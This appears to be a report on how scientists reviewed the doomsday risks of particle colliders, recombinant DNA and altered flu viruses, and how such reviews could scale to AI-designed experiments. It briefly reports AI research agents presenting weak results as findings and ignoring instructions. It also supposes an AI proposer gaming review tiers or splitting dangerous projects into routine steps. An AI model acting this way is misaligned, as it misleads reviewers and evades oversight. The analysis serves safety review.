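Brookhaven's four reviewers all worked elsewhere, but one of them, Wit Busza, had a stake in the outcome because he led PHOBOS, one of RHIC's first four experiments. CERN's first review also relied mostly on outsiders, but its second drew mainly on CERN's own theory division. Mangano helped write both the second review and the paper on which its conclusion about black holes relied. Giddings, his co-author on the paper, worked in California, but CERN had already approved him for a visiting position.

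CERN's director-general said that with this review the laboratory had "fulfilled every safety and environmental evaluation necessary" (Physics World, *CERN hopes LHC report will dispel doomsday fears*, 2008), but CERN itself had decided which evaluations were necessary.

The Scientific Policy Committee's check added some independence. None of the five panel members had written either of the documents they examined, and one of them, Gerard 't Hooft, had shared the 1999 Nobel Prize in Physics. They approved the conclusion but warned that the white dwarf argument would need further work before anyone applied it to much more powerful colliders. However, their four-page opinion contains no new calculations and repeats the mistake about seeing vacuum decay in distant galaxies. The committee also advises CERN's governing council on its scientific programme, so it was not independent of CERN.

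Johnson's main complaint is that there may be no disinterested experts. CERN has said half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and many of the rest know the people who do. Critics can also face consequences for speaking up. When Calogero criticised the RHIC reviews, he thanked several colleagues without naming them, to avoid linking them to his views. Ellis publicly called the LHC's opponents "nuts".

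CERN's defenders could reply that nobody else can follow the physics. Ellis suggested that Giddings and Mangano's paper might be too hard even for well-educated physicists from other fields. Defenders could also say that physicists would die with everyone else if they were wrong. Ellis's remark that the safety reviews were a "foregone conclusion" sounds less cynical in context, because he meant that evidence from cosmic rays refutes every new fear, and he added that people had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate this.

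Only a few people could have written the white dwarf argument, and they were likely to have ties to CERN, but checking a safety case doesn't always take a particle physicist. The RHIC panel's worst mistake, its "comfortable margin of error", was about the meaning of a probability, and any careful statistician could have caught it. An astronomer with no stake in colliders can check the age of a white dwarf. Having a stake in a laboratory makes mistakes more likely, but it doesn't prevent someone from finding them. Even Kent wasn't entirely an outsider, as he thanked CERN for financial support during his work.

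### The lawsuits

Some of the LHC's opponents asked judges to decide instead. In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, whose letter had started the RHIC debate, sued in a federal court in Hawaii for an order to stop the LHC. The court had no obvious power over a laboratory in Europe, so they relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires the American government to study the environmental effects of its major actions. They argued that it applied because the United States had helped pay for and build the LHC.

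Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because American involvement was too small for the law to apply. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" and suggested that the plaintiffs take their policy disagreement to politicians. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. Even if the plaintiffs had won, they would only have delayed American participation until the government had written an environmental study.

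The European cases fared no better:

- A Swiss court dismissed a 2008 suit because CERN's treaty with Switzerland protects it from legal action there. A similar treaty protects it in France.
- The European Court of Human Rights received a request for an emergency order to halt the LHC. It refused in a short email that gave no reasons.
- In Germany, a plaintiff tried to make the government use its CERN membership to prevent the collider from running at full power. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear her complaint in 2010, because she had not given a coherent account of how the harm would occur.

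None of these courts decided whether the LHC was safe. CERN's treaties require it to offer some way of settling private disputes, such as arbitration, but apparently nobody had asked for this by 2009. Suing an American laboratory would also be difficult. The government is immune from most lawsuits unless it agrees to them, and the main law under which it accepts injury claims excludes claims over policy judgements and allows only compensation after the harm is done.

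A judge who did consider the physics would have struggled. American courts can stop an activity temporarily if a plaintiff raises "serious questions" and would suffer far more than the defendant from a wrong decision. The end of the world easily meets the second condition, so the ruling would depend on whether the questions are serious. The judge might have only ten days to prepare for the hearing.

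The usual criteria for expert evidence don't help much either. Courts consider whether a theory can be tested, but a decisive test of this one might cause the disaster the plaintiffs fear. Courts also consider whether most scientists in the field accept the theory, but here the plaintiffs claim that those scientists have misjudged the risk.

Courts sometimes act to prevent a disaster before it becomes probable. In 1946 an American appeals court considered a Kentucky coal mine that might cause a landslide onto a railway. The lower court had refused to intervene, partly because a landslide would have to coincide with a passing train to kill anyone. The appeals court reversed that decision and declared that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Nobody could apply this literally to every experiment, since all of them carry some risk.

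### Judging the reviewers instead of the physics

Johnson proposed that judges examine how scientists reached their conclusion, which takes less physics than checking it. He took the idea partly from the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, where investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that damaged the shuttle. He suggested four lines of inquiry:

- **Theory.** How new is the science behind the safety argument, and is it still changing?
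- **Workmanship.** How many assumptions does the argument need, and who checked the data? Five of the eight white dwarfs that protect the Earth in Giddings and Mangano's argument came from a single 2007 paper, whose authors had no idea that anyone would use it this way.
- **Honest misjudgement.** Did the reviewers discourage doubt, or had they invested so much in the machine that they couldn't take the danger seriously?
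- **Self-interest.** Who would gain or lose if the review found a problem?

Judges could investigate these matters by ordering a laboratory to hand over documents and by questioning its staff under oath. Johnson later added the test of comparing what scientists say about their own experiment with what they say about other people's risks. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, dismissed the LHC's risk as negligible, but wrote of the financial crisis that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest. She admitted she didn't quite know how to resolve this. Johnson wants judges to review American agencies' decisions about risky experiments without their usual deference to the agencies' expertise.

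These questions would have exposed problems at both laboratories, including the RHIC panel's uncorrected report. But they only help estimate how likely a safety argument is to be wrong, not how likely a disaster would be if the argument is wrong. A biased team with a badly written report could still be proposing a harmless experiment, such as dropping a steel ball down a mine shaft.

Outsiders can also misread the history of an argument. Johnson lists black hole evaporation as a safety argument that CERN "abandoned", but the 2008 review kept it and added others. A judge would therefore still need a physicist to explain the answers, preferably one the court had chosen.

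### Agreeing on a limit in advance

Kent recommended that people agree on bounds for acceptable risk long before any potentially dangerous experiment, and even before the machine is finished. He wanted researchers to then find out, also well in advance, whether the experiment could meet those bounds, and he wanted the debate to include experts with no stake in it. He didn't expect everyone to accept a single number such as 10⁻²⁰, but he hoped for at least a range of carefully argued opinions that governments could draw on.

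An early decision matters because a laboratory can accept a strict limit much more easily before it has spent billions on a machine. By August 2008, Ellis was telling his colleagues that the best way to end the argument about the LHC was to get it working. Johnson pointed out that running the LHC wouldn't have proved it safe, since a dangerous black hole could grow inside the Earth for years before anyone noticed.

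## Which AI-designed experiments the method fits

The collider reviewers' method would suit some AI-designed experiments well and others hardly at all, depending mostly on whether the experiments involve apparatus, chemicals or living things.

### What AI systems do in research

Most AI-designed research documented by late 2026 was computational. Where it led to physical experiments, people usually carried them out. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, introduced a biology laboratory and research group it had formed that spring. Its agents, AI models that work through long tasks by themselves, searched DNA data and found an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic says its scientists gave "only high-level direction".

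About 950 agents took part, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, and nobody knows yet what the enzymes do.

It is also unclear how much the agents found by themselves. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper about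 the enzymes. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. A safety reviewer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because in both accounts an AI system helped choose what to test and people did the testing.

That division of labour may not last. The Insider reports that Anthropic's laboratory is also studying whether AI can run lab robots with little human involvement. Some laboratories already work this way on a small scale. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, where software picks recipes for inorganic materials and robots try them, reported making 41 materials in 17 days, although other chemists disputed whether any were new.

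Independent tests suggest that AI systems are better at carrying out research than at judging it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, and the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the researchers' own. But they dropped promising ideas after small tests on made-up or hand-picked data, and the graders clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A second model failed in much the same ways when it tried one of the questions. The test covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with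 newer models.

Two of the failures would matter in a safety review. The agents presented weak negative results as real findings. In a safety argument, the same mistake would mean treating a small test without an accident as proof of safety. The agents also ignored explicit instructions about how to spend their time and how long the paper should be, so a reviewer who approves an agent's written plan can't assume the agent will follow it.

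Checking is already a bottleneck where AI systems produce the most work. Anthropic says Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review now limits how fast Anthropic can work.

### What made the collider reviews possible

The collider reviewers had five advantages:

1. Somebody had named the hazard, so they could ask what a strangelet or a black hole would have to do to destroy the Earth.
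2. Theory usually gave a margin so wide that it could be badly wrong and the machine still safe.
3. Nature had already run the event many times, in cosmic-ray collisions.
4. The designers had settled the machine's energy, beams and planned number of collisions years ahead.
5. Someone could say no, because the machines needed public money and a director's approval.

The historical cases didn't fully meet all of these. The safety margin against igniting the air was only a factor of 1.6, RHIC later ran at more than 40 times its design luminosity, and nobody who could have refused did so. Still, these cases came much closer to meeting them than most AI-designed experiments would.

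| Condition | Physics apparatus | Chemicals and materials | Altered organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard named beforehand | Usually | Fire and poisoning, but often not slow effects on the environment | Infection and spread, but often not ecological effects |
| Wide margin from theory | Yes, at ordinary energies | For energy released, but rarely for toxicity | No |
| Natural precedent | Usually | Only for substances that nature makes | For transfers of existing genes, but weaker for new ones |
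| Settings fixed and known ahead | Yes for large machines | The quantity, but not later uses | No, because organisms multiply and evolve |
| Someone can say no | Yes for large machines | Sometimes | Sometimes, and people have done so |

### Physics apparatus

The method fits AI-designed apparatus best. In 2025 the physicist Mario Krenn and two colleagues published designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers and mirrors to measure faint ripples in space. A computer search had found the designs, and some should outperform the ones physicists had planned. A reviewer can list the highest energy, density and temperature that such a device would create and compare each with what happens in stars or cosmic-ray collisions. Large machines also take years to build, however quickly an AI system designs them, so there is time to review them.

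An AI search could still produce a worrying experiment, because it searches for arrangements that would almost never occur by chance. Cosmic rays collide at random, so they are no precedent for a carefully arranged experiment such as the converging wave of Higgs bosons that Strumia imagined. A reviewer should therefore check how the parts of an AI-designed experiment work together, even if each part involves only conditions found in nature.

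### Chemicals and materials

A chemical reaction releases at most a few electronvolts per atom, roughly a millionth of the energy Los Alamos assumed for fusing nitrogen. This limit rules out many physical disasters, whatever the new substance is.

Some feared chemical disasters would release energy, so theory can't rule them out on energy grounds and a safety review needs another argument. The chemists Gilbert Lewis and Merle Randall remarked in a 1923 textbook that air and water would release energy by turning into dilute nitric acid, and that people should hope nature never produces a catalyst for the reaction. The absence of such a catalyst over billions of years is reassuring about minerals and enzymes, but less so about catalysts that an AI system designs because they don't occur in nature.

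A worst-case calculation helps here because a catalyst doesn't make more of itself. Suppose one gram of a catalyst produced a tonne of acid every second, a million times its own weight. It would need about 60 million years to use up the oxygen in the atmosphere. The reviewer needs to know only how much of the catalyst the laboratory will make, and that it can't spread by itself.

The calculation requires someone to identify the hazard first, and chemists have missed important ones. When Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants in 1928, they tested the gases for toxicity and flammability, and the gases passed. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. The few grams in Midgley's laboratory were harmless. The danger came from the millions of tonnes that industry later released, so even a perfect review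 of the experiment would not have been enough.

### Natural gene exchange and recombinant DNA

Organisms can multiply, so limiting the starting quantity is much less reassuring. Biologists have therefore tried the physicists' other argument, natural precedent. The clearest example is the 1970s dispute over recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Scientists usually copied this DNA in *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that also lives in the human gut.

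Time's *Doomsday* reported that Robert Sinsheimer, who led biology at Caltech, feared the consequences of breaching nature's "evolutionary barrier" between different kinds of creatures. Even Cohen, a pioneer of recombinant DNA, wrote in *The Manipulation of Genes* that natural barriers normally stop unrelated organisms from exchanging genes. If they were right, recombinant bacteria had no natural precedent.

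Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard Medical School, argued in a 1977 lecture that they did. A shortened version appeared as The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*. His argument ran as follows:

1. Bacteria can take up loose DNA, and those in the gut constantly meet DNA from dying cells in its lining.
2. They rarely absorb it, but people produce some 10²⁰ to 10²² bacterial cells a day, so bacteria carrying mammalian DNA must have arisen innumerable times over millions of years.
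3. If such bacteria survived well, biologists would find stretches of mammalian DNA in *E. coli*, and they don't.
4. If such bacteria do exist unnoticed, laboratories could add little to what nature already makes.

This closely resembles the cosmic-ray argument, but Davis lacked an important number. Physicists had measured how many cosmic rays arrive, whereas he knew only how many bacteria there were, not how often one absorbed mammalian DNA. If the rate were one in 10¹⁵, between 100,000 and 10 million such bacteria would arise naturally each day worldwide, and a single laboratory might produce as many in one experiment. Over a million years, far more would still have arisen naturally than in that experiment, but if the true rate were zero, none would have. The third step doesn't help, because *E. coli* would also lack mammalian DNA if the transfers had never happened.

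Later discoveries mostly supported Davis, so he was probably right, but the evidence for his most important premise came after the argument. Berg (1995) wrote that the worry about crossing breeding barriers largely disappeared once scientists found that such exchanges occur in nature. In 2011 Mark Anderson and Hank Seifert of Northwestern University reported a fragment of human DNA in some strains of the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea. In interviews from 1990 and 1991, Sinsheimer (1992) also discussed the built-in limits to genetic recombination that scientists had come to understand, though he thought longer-range issues remained unsolved.

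George Wald, a Harvard biologist, had raised a different objection in *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (Wald, 1976). He pointed out that evolution had worked slowly over about three billion years and wiped out many creatures on the way, while a laboratory could put proteins into new surroundings overnight. Davis answered that selection among gut bacteria takes days and quickly eliminates most new strains. That is a good answer about bacteria, but people reproduce far more slowly and can't adapt to a new disease in days.

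Davis also listed conditions for a serious laboratory infection, much as the RHIC panel did for strangelets. He said that even with a strain known to carry a gene for a powerful toxin, four low probabilities would have to combine. Workers rarely swallow gut bacteria, the laboratory strain had lost much of its ability to live in people, foreign DNA would usually weaken it further, and safety rules required a deliberately crippled version. The last three all depend on the strain surviving poorly, so all three would fail if its DNA moved into a healthier strain. Davis recognised this and called the chance of such a transfer the important question.

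### Accident rates and pandemic influenza

Laboratories that handle germs also have a record of accidents, which the colliders lacked. Davis cited 423 infections over 25 years at Camp Detrick, the US Army's biological warfare laboratory, none of which spread to anyone outside. Another 150 infections at the Public Health Service's disease centre led to one onward case, in a relative, which makes one in 573 across the two sites.

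Four decades later, epidemiologists used accident records to argue for stopping some research. Scientists had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza in much the same way as people. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk from such work in three steps:

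1. American laboratories with the second-strictest level of containment had reported four infections among staff, in a survey covering 2,044 laboratory-years. That is a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection in one laboratory each year.
2. Simple models gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infected worker would start uncontrolled spread, so the chance of a pandemic was about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year.
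3. A pandemic might infect 24 to 38 per cent of seven billion people and kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected, or between about 20 million and 1.6 billion.

Multiplying the last two results gives 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The original paper gave the low end of the death toll as 2 million, which was ten times too low. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) corrected the error. A reader could have caught it, because a 0.01 per cent chance of killing 2 million people is 200 expected deaths, not the 2,000 the paper gave.

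In December 2014, Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had made one of the altered viruses, said that he preferred no numbers to ridiculous ones. The next month, he published his own estimate in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. Starting from the same accident survey, he calculated that his laboratory would cause an infection with onward spread less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table shows where that difference comes from, along with Lipsitch and Inglesby's answers from *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

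| Fouchier's assumption | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only virus infections count, and only ten people have access | 14 | Nothing shows that virus laboratories have fewer accidents |
| Airtight cabinets and trained staff | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | 3 | The accident record already includes many vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | The record partly includes this too, and the drugs may not work on an altered virus |
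| Treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Probably 5 to 8 at best |
| Quarantine | 100 | Arbitrary, and useless if nobody notices the infection |
| The virus suits ferrets better than people | 2 | This contradicts the reason for the research |

Fouchier's laboratory may well be much safer than average, and counting its extra precautions is fair. But most of his factors assume that the infected person works there and that somebody notices the exposure. In three incidents that had recently come to light at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of containment because they thought it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated. Vaccination and quarantine at the laboratory that sends the material don't protect workers at the one that receives it. Suppose such a mistake infects someone once in 10,000 laboratory-years, an invented figure, and the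 infection has a 5 per cent chance of spreading. That alone gives a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, more than 100,000 times Fouchier's highest estimate.

The accident record can't support Fouchier's figure either. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, noted that Fouchier put the rate of infections at one in a million per laboratory-year, 2,000 times lower than the rate from the accident survey. If nobody has had an accident in *n* years, the 95 per cent upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3/*n*, so even 2,044 laboratory-years without a virus infection would show only that the rate was below about 0.15 per cent. Confirming Fouchier's figure from accident records alone would take three million laboratory-years without an infection.

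Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is therefore the better starting point for an ordinary laboratory, though it has problems too. The survey didn't report how many of the 2,044 laboratory-years belonged to laboratories at the relevant level, so the true infection rate at that level was probably higher. The death toll is based on the assumption that a virus that spreads between ferrets would also spread between people. Fouchier doubted this, but he had once described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". If he was right to doubt it, the risk was lower, but so was the benefit, because the ferret results would be less useful for predicting a pandemic.

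Natural precedent doesn't show that influenza experiments are safe, because natural influenza viruses have caused a pandemic about every 30 years. Fouchier used this record to argue that the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. This is the asteroid test again, and Kent's objection applies, since one danger doesn't justify adding another. In reply to Klotz, Fouchier (2015) added that many of the arguments against his work apply equally to natural pathogens. This is true of the arguments about accidents, but a reviewer could take it as a reason for more care with natural pathogens.

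American policy similarly distinguishes natural pathogens from altered ones. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the framework the government adopted in 2017 for "enhanced" pathogens excludes those found in nature, however dangerous they are.

### Who has stopped an experiment

Unlike the collider physicists, who never paused their work, biologists voluntarily suspended some recombinant DNA research. In February 1975, about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed on how to resume it. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the controversy to a 1971 telephone call in which the microbiologist Robert Pollack challenged Paul Berg's plan to combine DNA from a monkey tumour virus with bacterial DNA.

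In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to pause the ferret work for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it themselves after a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The US government stopped new funding for such work from 2014 to 2017.

These pauses worked because few people could do the research and most of them knew one another or shared a funder. The 2014 pause covered government-funded research, and laboratories without government funding were only encouraged to join. It would not have bound a company with its own laboratory and AI system. Anthropic says its laboratory doesn't handle pathogens that can infect people and uses only the two lowest of the four standard safety levels. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's announcement mentions no outside oversight of the laboratory.

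### Dangers that nobody has named

Bridgman's complaint to Bethe, that nobody can foresee every danger, applies to all three kinds of experiment. Experts missed one serious danger, ozone loss, for 46 years. Dangers are probably even harder to foresee in AI-designed experiments, which may combine fields in ways that no single expert knows well.

The best reply is that natural precedent, unlike a worst-case calculation, covers hazards nobody has listed. If cosmic rays have made the same collisions as the LHC countless times and the stars are still there, then no effect of those collisions destroys stars, including effects physicists haven't imagined. Davis's argument is equally broad. If gut bacteria have been picking up mammalian DNA for millions of years, natural selection has tested the results against every hazard at once.

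But the reply holds only where the natural event and the experiment are alike in every way that matters, and a reviewer often can't tell which differences matter without a particular danger in mind. For example, the difference in speed between cosmic-ray and collider products matters for black holes but not for vacuum decay. Natural precedent therefore covers some unnamed dangers, but not those that depend on a difference nobody has thought to check.

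A reviewer can partly deal with this by listing how the experiment differs from natural cases instead of listing its dangers. For a recombinant bacterium, the list might include how many copies the laboratory makes, whether the new gene is complete and active, and whether people will carry the bacterium to places it could not reach by itself. A short list suggests that the method fits. The reviewer can also look for natural cases that match the experiment on each item, as Giddings and Mangano did with white dwarfs.

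By this standard, AI-designed organisms range from fairly familiar to completely new. The enzymes that Claude found already exist in viruses, so they have at least that natural precedent, although moving them into human cells would be new. A protein that an AI system designs from scratch has a weaker precedent, and mirror-image bacteria, whose molecules would be reversed versions of those in all known life, would have none.

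## Reviewing thousands of proposals

Even where the physicists' method fits an AI-designed experiment, somebody has to apply it. RHIC's review took little work for such a large machine. Four physicists worked on it from July to late September 1999, which is at most about 0.8 person-years. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999), close to 1,000 scientists from 90 institutions were going to work on the experiments. If they all worked full-time for the planned ten years, the review added less than a hundredth of a per cent to the labour.

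That much review work is impractical for small experiments. If AI systems proposed 100,000 physical experiments a year, giving each a review like RHIC's would take 80,000 full-time reviewers. The 100,000 figure is illustrative, not a forecast, but about 110 robotic laboratories could run that many experiments at the pace the A-Lab reported in 2023. One-hour reviews would take only about 60 full-time reviewers, but nobody can check a calculation like the strangelet one in an hour.

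Reviewers can save some work by waiting until somebody has chosen which proposals to test. For example, a reviewer who looked only at the 20 enzyme systems that Anthropic's agents shortlisted would have had 175 times less to read than one who looked at every candidate.

### How small risks add up

The risks of separate experiments add up, as the risks of a collider's collisions do. If 100,000 unrelated experiments each carried an annual risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹, the limit that Dar and colleagues calculated for a year of RHIC, their combined risk would be one in 5,000 a year.

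A government that sets a yearly limit on total risk therefore has to divide that limit among the proposals. The table shows each proposal's share, divided equally, for three of the standards Kent discussed.

| Yearly limit for all experiments together | Share for each of 10 | Share for each of 1,000 | Share for each of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid test: 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| British radiation policy: 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻²⁰ |
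| The same, counting future lives: 10⁻²² | 10⁻²³ | 10⁻²⁵ | 10⁻²⁷ |

Safety arguments can't support most of these numbers. By the error formula in *Probing the Improbable*, an argument with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed can lower the estimated chance of disaster by a factor of at most about 1,000. Suppose a reviewer would put the chance of disaster at one in a million before seeing any safety argument. One such argument then supports a bound of 10⁻⁹, so a single experiment uses up the yearly limit under the asteroid test. Two independent arguments support 10⁻¹², which is enough for 1,000 experiments but not for 100,000. If a tenth of each argument's chance of being flawed comes from flaws they share, the two support only about 10⁻¹⁰, and ten experiments use up the limit. Under the British radiation standard, even two independent arguments are too weak for one experiment.

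In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent considered the objection that strict limits are "impossibly Utopian" and would stop many human activities. He thought this worry was premature without specific examples, but accepted that people would have to reconsider a policy that nobody could apply consistently. A very large number of small experiments is such an example if they all have to share one limit equally.

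But equal shares make little sense, because most experiments have no plausible way to cause a global disaster. If only ten of the 100,000 do, those ten can share nearly the whole limit. The acceptable risk also depends on an experiment's benefits. At Posner's price of $600 trillion for human extinction, an experiment worth $10,000 justifies a risk of at most 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, and less once its cost is subtracted. A low-benefit experiment with a real chance of causing a global disaster is therefore rarely worth doing, and a reviewer's main job is to find the few proposals with that risk.

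### Screening a million proposals

At the assumed rate, AI systems would produce a million proposals in ten years. Suppose ten of these are dangerous, and a filter catches 99 per cent of dangerous proposals and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. On average, it would flag 9.9 dangerous proposals and miss 0.1, and would also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. The table shows the results for other filters.

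| Dangerous proposals the filter catches | Harmless ones it flags | Total it flags | Dangerous share of those | Dangerous ones it misses, on average | Chance that it misses at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 10,010 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1,010 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 50,010 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 90% | 1% | 10,009 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 | 65% |

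The workload is manageable. If a specialist spends a day on each of the 10,000 proposals that the first filter flags, the work takes about 45 person-years, or four or five people for the whole decade. Staying alert is harder, because these people will read about 1,000 harmless proposals for every dangerous one and will probably come to expect false alarms. If they recognise only nine in ten of the dangerous proposals, they will miss about one over the decade, ten times as many as the filter misses, so improving the filter's catch rate would hardly help.

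Whether 0.1 missed proposals is acceptable depends on how much harm a dangerous proposal could do. It would be excellent if the dangers were fires and poisonings. But if each dangerous proposal has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a global disaster, the filter leaves a risk of 10⁻⁴ over ten years, or 10⁻⁵ a year, which is 10,000 times too high for the asteroid test. To pass, the filter could miss no more than one dangerous proposal in a million. Nobody could confirm that by testing, because the filter would have to catch about three million dangerous test proposals in a row.

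Confirming even the 99 per cent figure would take about 300 such test cases in a row without a miss. Real dangerous proposals are rare, so a tester would have to invent the cases, and invented dangers may be easier to spot than real ones.

### One argument for a whole class

A reviewer doesn't need a new safety argument for every experiment if many of them create the same conditions. Busza and colleagues called black holes and vacuum decay "generic concerns" that people ought to consider each time a new machine reaches higher energies. If a later machine stays within the conditions already reviewed, its reviewers can reuse the earlier argument.

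The cosmic-ray argument about vacuum decay can cover many colliders at once. By the RHIC panel's formula, cosmic rays have produced about 4 × 10⁴³ head-on collisions between iron nuclei at ten times RHIC's energy, and more at lower energies. If 1,000 colliders within that energy range each produced as many iron collisions as the gold collisions planned for RHIC, the total would be 2 × 10¹⁴. Dividing this by the cosmic-ray count gives a limit of 5 × 10⁻³⁰ on the risk of vacuum decay from all 1,000 machines together. If the review took 0.8 person-years, that would be less than an hour and a half per collider.

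Risk also adds up differently when experiments share a safety argument. A certain kind of collision either can trigger vacuum decay or can't, and most of the doubt is about whether physicists have the right answer. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that they are wrong and that any collider in the class would destroy the Earth. Building 1,000 of them then carries the same one in a billion risk as building one, because the machines are either all harmless or all deadly. A thousand unrelated experiments, each with its own one in a billion chance of disaster, would carry a total risk of one in a million.

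The drawback is that one mistake affects every experiment in the class. For example, the observer-selection flaw in the vacuum-decay argument weakened the safety case for every collider that relied on that argument between 1983 and 2005.

It can also be hard to say where a class ends. A rule that approved every collider experiment below RHIC's energy would have let through collisions that Busza and colleagues considered riskier than RHIC's. They thought a dangerous strangelet was more likely at older, lower-energy accelerators, though still immeasurably unlikely. Kent showed that the type of nucleus might matter too, and for black holes the speed of the collision products matters. Anyone arguing that a whole class is safe therefore has to state every condition the argument relies on. For vacuum decay, these would include the nuclei, the highest energy, the number of collisions and whether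 the collisions are random or deliberately arranged. Ordinary software can then check whether a proposal belongs to the class.

### Sorting proposals into tiers

Proposals that fit an approved class need only that simple check. Others might need a specialist, and a full panel could concentrate on experiments that would create conditions with no natural precedent. Suppose that 99,000 of the 100,000 yearly proposals fit an approved class and take 15 minutes each, 990 take a specialist a week each, and ten get a panel like RHIC's plus a red team of the same size. The total is about 54 person-years instead of 80,000. The shares are invented, but the saving is so large that the conclusion would hold even if they were quite wrong.

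The sorting should depend on how bad the worst outcome could be, as well as how likely it seems. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes its title as a slogan for this principle, meaning that the greater the potential damage, the lower the bar should be for taking a risk seriously. A one in a billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, which easily justifies months of work by a panel, while the same chance of killing five technicians doesn't.

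In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposed an international court to consider whether scientific experiments are safe, according to *Can big government fend off human extinction* (2020), a hostile review from the Washington Legal Foundation. Such a court could serve as the top tier. Ord wrote that he "would envisage very few experiments being denied". The reviewer found this naive, arguing that judges gain prestige by expanding the range of cases they can decide.

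*Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations*, a more sympathetic commentary, notes that none of the more than 50 recommendations in the book's appendix is aimed specifically at radical experiments. Ord nevertheless put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in 50 from a group of risks that includes radical experiments, nanotechnology, dystopias and aliens.

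A court with a narrow remit seems reasonable for a few machines like RHIC. A fixed rule, such as hearing only cases where an experiment could cause a global disaster and has no natural precedent, would also limit the growth that the reviewer feared. But with 100,000 proposals a year, the court would see only the cases sent to it, so safety would depend more on the people or software sorting the proposals than on the judges.

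Proposers will want to stay in the lowest tier, and an AI system that writes proposals may learn which descriptions keep its proposals there. It could also split a dangerous project into small steps that each look routine. Random audits only partly solve the first problem. If auditors thoroughly check 1,000 proposals from the lowest tier and find none misplaced, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.3 per cent. That would still allow about 300 misplaced proposals a year. To catch split projects, reviewers have to look at everything a laboratory or AI system has proposed, and at any materials it plans to reuse.

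### How well AI systems find hazards and errors

AI systems could read every proposal. Recent tests suggest they would find some problems that people miss, but aren't yet reliable enough to approve risky experiments alone.

*LABSHIELD* (2026) tested 33 AI models that handle both images and text on laboratory hazards, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and some designed for robots. All of them did clearly worse than human experts. Models that reasoned step by step were less likely to underestimate a hazard, but models still consistently underestimated the most severe hazards, which are the ones a safety reviewer most needs to recognise. Good answers to multiple-choice questions also didn't guarantee safe behaviour in realistic settings, so a high score on a written safety exam would be weak evidence of a model's fitness as a reviewer. *LABSHIELD* tests how models understand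 and plan for a laboratory scene, which is closer to supervising a robot than to reading a research proposal.

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find errors in scientific papers. They collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 per cent of the errors, and only 6.1 per cent of the problems it reported matched a known error. The other models scored close to zero. Over eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again.

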